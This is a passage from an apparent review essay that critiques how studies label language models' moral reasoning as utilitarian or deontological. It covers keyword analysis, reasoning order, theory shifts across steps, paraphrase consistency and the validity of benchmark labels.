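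All five models would switch the trolley to save five people, and all five called the verdict utilitarian. That label can be correct without showing whether other theories agree. Most of the deontologists in the PhilPapers survey would also switch the trolley, so a model reasoning as a deontologist could have reached the same verdict.

Madur also searched the models' reasoning for words associated with each theory, such as "categorical imperative". For DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, the theory whose words appeared most often matched the named theory at least 90% of the time. The rate was 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude, but only 25 of Claude's 286 reasoning texts contained any of the words. Claude tended to write about respecting someone's autonomy without using a textbook term, which a word count would miss. Even a perfect match would show only that a model's vocabulary was consistent.

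The design of the question can make the label even less informative. One prompt in *Where Paths Split* (2026) requires a verdict first, then one sentence that must begin by naming either deontology or utilitarianism. A model that approved of an act because it was kind or loyal would still have to name one of the two.

A model's reasons and choices both depend on whether it reasons before or after it decides. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can save only one of two people or groups. The models either reasoned before choosing or explained their choice afterwards. Another model sorted their reasons into eight consequentialist kinds, such as saving the most lives, and eight deontological kinds, such as treating everyone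 equally.

When models reasoned before choosing, about 53% of their reasons were consequentialist, compared with 62% when they explained a choice they had already made. The paper's abstract describes the reasoning before a choice as mostly deontological, but the average over all models is slightly consequentialist. Yet models favored saving the larger group more when they reasoned first, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.64 when they chose first, on a scale from 0 (always saving one person) to 1 (always saving the larger group).

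Models that often appealed to equality also tended to save the larger group. Samway and colleagues classify equality as a deontological reason, but utilitarians believe in it too, and someone who thinks that every life counts equally has a good reason to save five people instead of one. The theory a reason is classified under is therefore a poor guide to the verdict. An and Du had Claude reason from a theory before it chose, so the theory could have affected the choice.

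Verdicts can also change while the theory stays the same. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in six languages and found that they often judged the same moral question differently depending on the language. Yet in the reasoning of the one model analysed for its use of ethical theories, utilitarianism was the most prominent theory in every language except Hindi, where deontology was. A model that reasons about consequences in both Arabic and Russian can still reach different verdicts, because it may predict different consequences or weigh them differently.

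### Reasoning that moves between theories

A single label is also accurate only if the model used one theory throughout. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three models reason about 1,200 scenarios in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among the five theories used in MoReBench-Theory, according to how much the step relied on each. The theory with the most points changed between consecutive steps 55–58% of the time, and it stayed the same throughout in only 16–18% of answers.

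The leading theory typically received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small shift in emphasis could count as a switch. Some apparent switches may also be steps within a single theory. For example, a Ross-style pluralist deciding whether a doctor should break a confidence would consider the promise to the patient, then the danger to other people, then what loyalty requires. If each step were scored separately, the pluralist's reasoning might seem to move through three theories.

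Huang and colleagues also had six OpenAI models answer 100 scenarios, either choosing their own approach or using each of the five theories in turn. With step-by-step instructions, the models' answers matched the human labels 60.8% of the time when they chose freely and 53.4% when they used an assigned theory. Without those instructions, the rates were almost the same, at 53.8% and 54.0%.

If the theories mostly agree with common sense in clear cases, a model that applied one correctly should lose little accuracy. The 7.4-point drop could mean that the theories disagree with common sense more often than philosophers suppose, but it is at least as likely that the models misapplied them. The 53.4% is an average over all five theories, including contractarianism, on which models did badly in MoReBench-Theory. Some of the scenarios also came from ETHICS, where a correct utilitarian answer can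 differ from the label.

### Checking the labels

A usable label should stay the same when the prompt is reworded. To test this, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, combined four scenarios with three theories and worded each combination three ways. They gave the 36 prompts to three small models, translated the answers into logical formulas and checked whether answers to different wordings contradicted each other. This happened in 25% of pairs of answers for deontology and 22% for utilitarianism. The rate was highest, at 78%, for deontological prompts about lying to a mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband.

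That figure is much less alarming in context, because it comes from nine pairs of answers to prompts that differed in meaning as well as wording. One prompt described the lie as breaking a universal duty of truthfulness, while another described telling the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect her. Both then included the question "Is this morally correct?", where "this" meant the lie in one prompt and telling the truth in the other.

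The test for contradictions was also too sensitive. In one example from Nokhiz and colleagues, one answer concludes that whether the lie is right depends on motives and consequences, and the other that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. They treat these as inconsistent, but most people would read both as "it depends". Larger models were much more consistent when the paraphrases were closer. Each of Madur's five models gave the same yes-or-no verdict on at least nine of ten reworded pairs, though Madur didn't assign them a theory to judge by.

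The dementia prompts show a weakness in asking for "the deontological verdict", since a strict Kantian would forbid the lie and a follower of Ross could permit it. A researcher who names one of these versions of deontology in the prompt should get more consistent labels and will know which version they represent.

Labels can be wrong even if they are consistent and another model can learn to predict them. An and Du trained Qwen3-4B on the split scenarios for one theory at a time, then tested it on 50 it hadn't seen. The training rewarded it for picking the labelled act and for using the theory's vocabulary. Training on the utilitarian labels raised its score for matching utilitarianism, relative to the other theories, from 0.21 to 0.96. Training on the deontological labels raised the score for deontology from 0.21 to 0.66, while training on the virtue labels brought no improvement.

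The utilitarian result shows that the labels follow a pattern, but the pattern could be very simple. The counts above imply that the utilitarian label favours the second act in 136 to 150 of the 171 split scenarios. A model that always picked the second act would therefore match the label in about 79–87% of them without any moral reasoning. Balancing the scenarios so that each theory favoured the rule-breaking act in half of them would rule out this shortcut.

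The best check is for philosophers to relabel some of the scenarios without seeing the model's answers, as Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin did for ETHICS. The sample needs to include unanimous scenarios as well as split ones, because checking only the splits would bias the result, even though they look the most doubtful. Suppose 30% of An and Du's 171 splits are labelling mistakes where the theories really agree, and the theories really disagree in 10% of the 509 scenarios labelled unanimous. Checking only the splits would lower the rate of disagreement from 25% to 18%. Checking both groups would find about 120 real splits in the first and 51 in the second, so the rate would still be 25%, although about 100 scenarios had a wrong label.
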